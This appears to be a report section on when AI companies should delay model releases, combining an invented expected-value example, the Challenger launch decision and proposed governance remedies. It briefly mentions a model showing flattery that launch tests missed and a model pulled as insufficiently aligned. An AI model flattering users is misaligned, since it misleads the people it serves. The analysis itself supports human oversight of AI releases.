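Outsiders can easily check whether a company has delayed a release, because customers would notice a new model. Training and internal use are much harder to check. A data centre's electricity use might show that its chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. An assessor would have to look at records of what the chips were running, and at which models the company's engineers were using.

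Embedded assessors could do this, and Amodei calls embedding them the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable. They would need to see every large training run and every model that staff use, at every company in the agreement. Ideally, one organisation would assess all the companies, using the same definition of a pause. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but OpenAI has agreed to show it only one training run, so METR couldn't confirm that OpenAI wasn't running another.

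## How should a decision-maker weigh a recommendation to delay?

No law or agreement specifies when companies should wait, so an executive who receives a recommendation to delay has to judge whether the delay is worth its cost. That depends on how likely the model is to have a serious defect, how much harm the defect would do, and how much of the risk the extra time would remove. The executive can only estimate these things, but a simple calculation shows which estimates matter most.

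### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of a company's finished models have a serious defect. Its safety staff flag 80% of the defective models and 10% of the sound ones. They have just flagged a new model and asked for three more weeks of testing, which would find and fix 60% of serious defects and cost $200 million.

To see how much the alarm means, imagine 1,000 finished models:

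- 20 are defective, and staff raise an alarm about 16 of them.
- 980 are sound, and staff raise an alarm about 98 of them.
- Staff therefore raise 114 alarms, and 16 of them are right. That is about 14%.

The alarm is probably false, but a defect is now seven times as likely as it seemed before.

Three weeks of testing would remove 60% of that 14% risk, or about 8.4 percentage points. If a defect would cause harm worth H, the delay prevents 0.084 × H of harm on average. The delay is worth its $200 million cost if H is greater than $200 million ÷ 0.084, or about $2.4 billion.

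If the executive had not heard from the staff, the chance of a defect would be 2%, and the delay would pay only if the harm exceeded about $16.7 billion. If the staff had examined the model and raised no alarm, the chance would fall to about 0.45% (4 of the remaining 886 models), and the harm would have to exceed about $74 billion. The lack of an alarm from a good safety team is therefore useful evidence too, but only if its members feel free to raise one.

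The result depends heavily on how often staff object to sound models. The table changes that number and keeps the others the same.

| Share of sound models that staff object to | Chance of a defect after an alarm | Delay pays if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | 14% | $2.4 billion |
| 30% | 5% | $6.5 billion |
| 50% | 3% | $10.5 billion |

Even a team that objects to half of all sound models provides some information. A company could estimate how often its own team objects to sound models by recording every objection and checking later whether the model caused trouble.

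### Who bears the harm?

So far the example includes all the harm, whoever suffers it. If the company would bear only 10% of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own break-even point after the alarm is ten times as high, at about $24 billion.

Suppose the defect would do $10 billion of damage. The delay would prevent about $840 million of harm on average and cost $200 million, so it is worthwhile for society. But the company's share of the prevented harm is $84 million, so it would lose $116 million on average by waiting. An executive can therefore agree with the safety staff about every probability and still have a financial reason to launch.

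This gap would exist for any harm between $2.4 billion and $24 billion. Lawmakers could narrow it by making companies pay for more of the damage they cause. If the company bore 20% of the harm, its break-even point would fall to about $12 billion. It would fall by the same amount if the delay cost half as much, perhaps because rivals were waiting too.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers much larger harms. A company that bore a tenth of a $200 billion loss would easily gain by waiting after the alarm. But few companies could pay $20 billion, and one that expected to pay just 1% of the loss would gain by waiting only if the loss exceeded about $240 billion. The financial incentive to be careful can therefore be weakest for the largest disasters.

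### Where the calculation fails

The 2% is the least reliable number because companies have too little experience of catastrophic defects to know how common they are. If only one model in 1,000 had such a defect, the break-even point after the alarm would be $42 billion, and at one in 10,000 it would be $417 billion. Anyone who wants to launch can therefore make the calculation favor launching by choosing a low enough starting probability.

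It may be more useful to calculate how likely a defect must be to justify the delay. If the harm would be $10 billion, three weeks of testing is worth its cost as long as the chance of a defect is above about 3.3%. An executive who can't say whether the chance is 5% or 20% can still agree that it is above 3.3%. If the staff and the executive disagree about even that, they at least know what to discuss.

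The average outcome is also a poor guide when the harm is permanent. The company can end a delay at any time but can't reverse deaths caused by a launch. A cautious executive might therefore wait even when launching has a slightly better average outcome, much as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim.

How far a company can reverse a release depends on how it releases the model. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it offered GPT-3 through its own servers in 2020 partly because it could then adjust access if harmful uses appeared, which it couldn't do with a downloadable model. But withdrawing access helps only if the company notices the problem in time, and the company can't take back instructions that a user has already copied.

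Sometimes more testing would reveal very little. If three more weeks would find only 10% of defects, the break-even point in the example rises to about $14 billion. That is a reason to skip the extra testing, but it doesn't make the model safer to launch. Staff might do better to recommend a restricted release, or to drop the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a few employees used a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring, then restored limited access. Small-scale use can therefore reveal problems that another month of the same tests would miss, though it means the company is experimenting on its own systems.

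Finally, the calculation leaves out people who would benefit from the model. Suppose 50 million users would each gain $2 a week from having the new model instead of the old one. A three-week delay would cost them $300 million, raising the total cost to $500 million and the break-even point to $5.9 billion. But some of the $200 million the company would lose would go to rivals that served its customers in the meantime, so society would lose less than the company does.

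### Challenger and the burden of proof

People who argue about probabilities also have to decide what happens if nobody can prove their case. Engineers and managers faced this problem on the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing the seven people aboard, after rubber-like seals called O-rings failed to hold in hot gas at a joint in one of the booster rockets.

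The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the argument over whether to launch from testimony. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown past some of them. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that colder seals would be too stiff to close the joint in time. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

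NASA managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. When someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

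Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation.

Lund later told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always needed to show it was ready to fly. Mulloy denied telling the company to reconsider, and Hardy said nobody had prevented anyone from speaking. So NASA may not have meant to reverse the burden of proof, but Lund and Boisjoly both testified that they felt it had.

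The engineers could not have met that burden. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail even on the day of the disaster. Anyone who claimed to have proved that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

The safety staff in the worked example couldn't meet the same standard. After they object, the chance of a defect is 14%, so they can't show that the model is probably dangerous, although the delay may be well justified. To get the chance above 50% while still catching 80% of the defects, they would have to object to no more than about 1.6% of sound models, and very few teams could be that selective.

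Thiokol's engineers nearly had a veto over the launch, because Hardy had said he would respect their company's advice, but they lost it when their own managers changed that advice. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Commission they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit. An AI company could repeat this mistake if a manager softened the safety team's recommendation before the chief executive saw it.

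### The normalization of deviance

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) concludes that the Challenger accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". She began her research expecting to confirm the best-known account, in which NASA managers under pressure to keep to a schedule knowingly broke the rules, but documents and interviews changed her mind.

For years, NASA had been finding damaged O-rings after flights. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and classified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight returned safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept what they would once have considered a warning.

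Commission members were angry that Mulloy had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters. Vaughan found that a constraint required an extra review, and that a waiver was a signed record allowing an exception after that review. NASA had followed its rules. The engineers who opposed the launch had also helped write the earlier assessments that called the damage acceptable.

Vaughan also argues that the Commission heard a biased sample of witnesses. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch. NASA did not always put its schedule first, since the same booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay.

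The Presidential Commission also found that NASA and Thiokol failed to recognize the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Its account differs from hers mainly over whether managers knew they were doing something wrong. This matters for prevention because NASA could have replaced a few managers who broke the rules, but if the rules let everyone gradually accept more risk, their replacements would probably have done the same.

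Boisjoly objected that Vaughan made the engineers "sound like puppets". He was right that people still had choices that night. Lund could have refused to change his recommendation, and following the rules didn't make changing it a good decision.

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch criteria. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster (an invented figure), NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

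OpenAI's testing times may be an example of normalization. Staff did not want to repeat GPT-4o's one-week test, yet some later models reportedly got even less time. Better automation may have justified some of this change, but the success of earlier launches would not have, since a company can be lucky several times.

### Where the comparison is weak

A shuttle launch happens all at once and nobody can reverse it, but a company can give a model to 100 customers, watch what happens and then decide whether to expand access. The comparison between a release and a launch fits better when the company publishes the model for anyone to download, or when the danger is a single catastrophic act.

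Thiokol's engineers also understood their problem better than AI safety staff often do. They knew which part might fail, how, and what would make it safer. In their first call with NASA that day, they suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, when it would be warmer. Safety staff who don't understand why a model behaves strangely can't say how long they will need, so their request is harder to grant.

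Staff at AI companies may face more pressure than Thiokol's engineers did, because AI companies worry that a rival will soon release a better model, while NASA had no similar worry about the shuttle.

Hindsight also makes the Challenger case look clearer than it was. Few people remember the warnings before flights that landed safely. Vaughan thinks hindsight distorted the Commission's choice of witnesses, and it could mislead people into concluding from one disaster that managers should accept every recommendation to delay.

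### Remedies and their costs

**A company should set its criteria before the results arrive.** Mulloy reasonably complained about getting a new rule on the eve of a launch. If NASA had set a minimum temperature for the joints months earlier, Thiokol's engineers would not have had to win an argument that night. An AI company can likewise write down before testing which results would stop a release, so that a bad score is harder to dismiss.

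Fixed criteria can miss unexpected problems, as OpenAI found when it had no launch test for flattery. One solution is to let staff add a reason to wait at any time, but relax the criteria only for the next model. This would make unnecessary delays more likely, since the company would have to keep a badly chosen limit for one launch.

The company also has to choose a good measure. Hours after Amodei proposed his law, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without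 reaching the limit.

**Those who want to proceed should have to argue that it is safe.** This is the purpose of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough. Under this approach, Thiokol would have had to show that its seals worked at 26°F, even if no one could prove that they would fail.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms during training already works this way, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure that OpenAI's proposal to use safety cases for training would be enough, but thought fully implementing it would be a huge improvement.

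A safety case takes time to write, and the people writing it may leave out unfavorable evidence because they want to launch. Thiokol certified in writing that the boosters were ready, yet the Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of review papers. A company therefore needs someone whose job is to find flaws in the safety case.

The staff who recommend a delay also need to know what would count as safe enough, since nobody can prove that a model carries no risk. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 commentary by a former White House staffer, argues that US officials, who have informal control over releases, will refuse every request if they have no standard for deciding that a model is safe.

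**An executive who rejects safety staff's advice should have to give written reasons.** This is the easiest remedy here, since an executive could write a page in an hour. The page should include the staff's original advice in their own words. On the morning of the Challenger launch, the director of NASA's Marshall centre saw a fax of Thiokol's final recommendation and took it to mean that everyone now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many Thiokol engineers opposed the launch. The main drawback of a written record is that a court might later read it.

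**Safety staff should have a separate reporting line.** Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell the next level up about the dispute. A direct line to senior officials would have let the engineers go around him. But those officials couldn't have examined every concern themselves. The shuttle had about 60,000 components, and more than 700 were in the same official risk category as the boosters. By the time the thick packages of risk charts reached NASA's top review, staff had reduced them to two pages and a ten-minute discussion.

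An independent team can also lose touch with the engineers and hear about problems late. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* adds that a central risk team may become a place where people file warnings without acting on them. A sensible compromise is to keep some safety staff with the engineers, but let them send a disputed recommendation directly to the final decision-maker and the board.

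**A company should not announce a launch date until testing ends.** Waiting would have helped GPT-4o's testers. The company would lose some publicity, and business customers would have less time to prepare, but it could reduce both problems by announcing a season instead of a day. Managers would still have private target dates, but they could miss one without explaining the delay to the public.

### Questions for judging a decision

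An outsider will rarely know enough to repeat the calculation. These questions can still help distinguish a careful decision from a lucky one:

1. What did the safety staff ask for, and would it have reduced the risk?
2. Did the company launch because it had good evidence of safety, or because nobody could prove the model was dangerous?
3. Did it set its criteria before seeing the results, and did it later relax them?
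4. Did the person who decided see the staff's original advice and answer it in writing?
5. How quickly could the company notice a serious problem, and could it undo the harm?
6. Who would suffer if the company was wrong, and how much of the cost would it pay?
7. Had it accepted the same problem before, and does it have any evidence that this was safe besides the lack of an accident?
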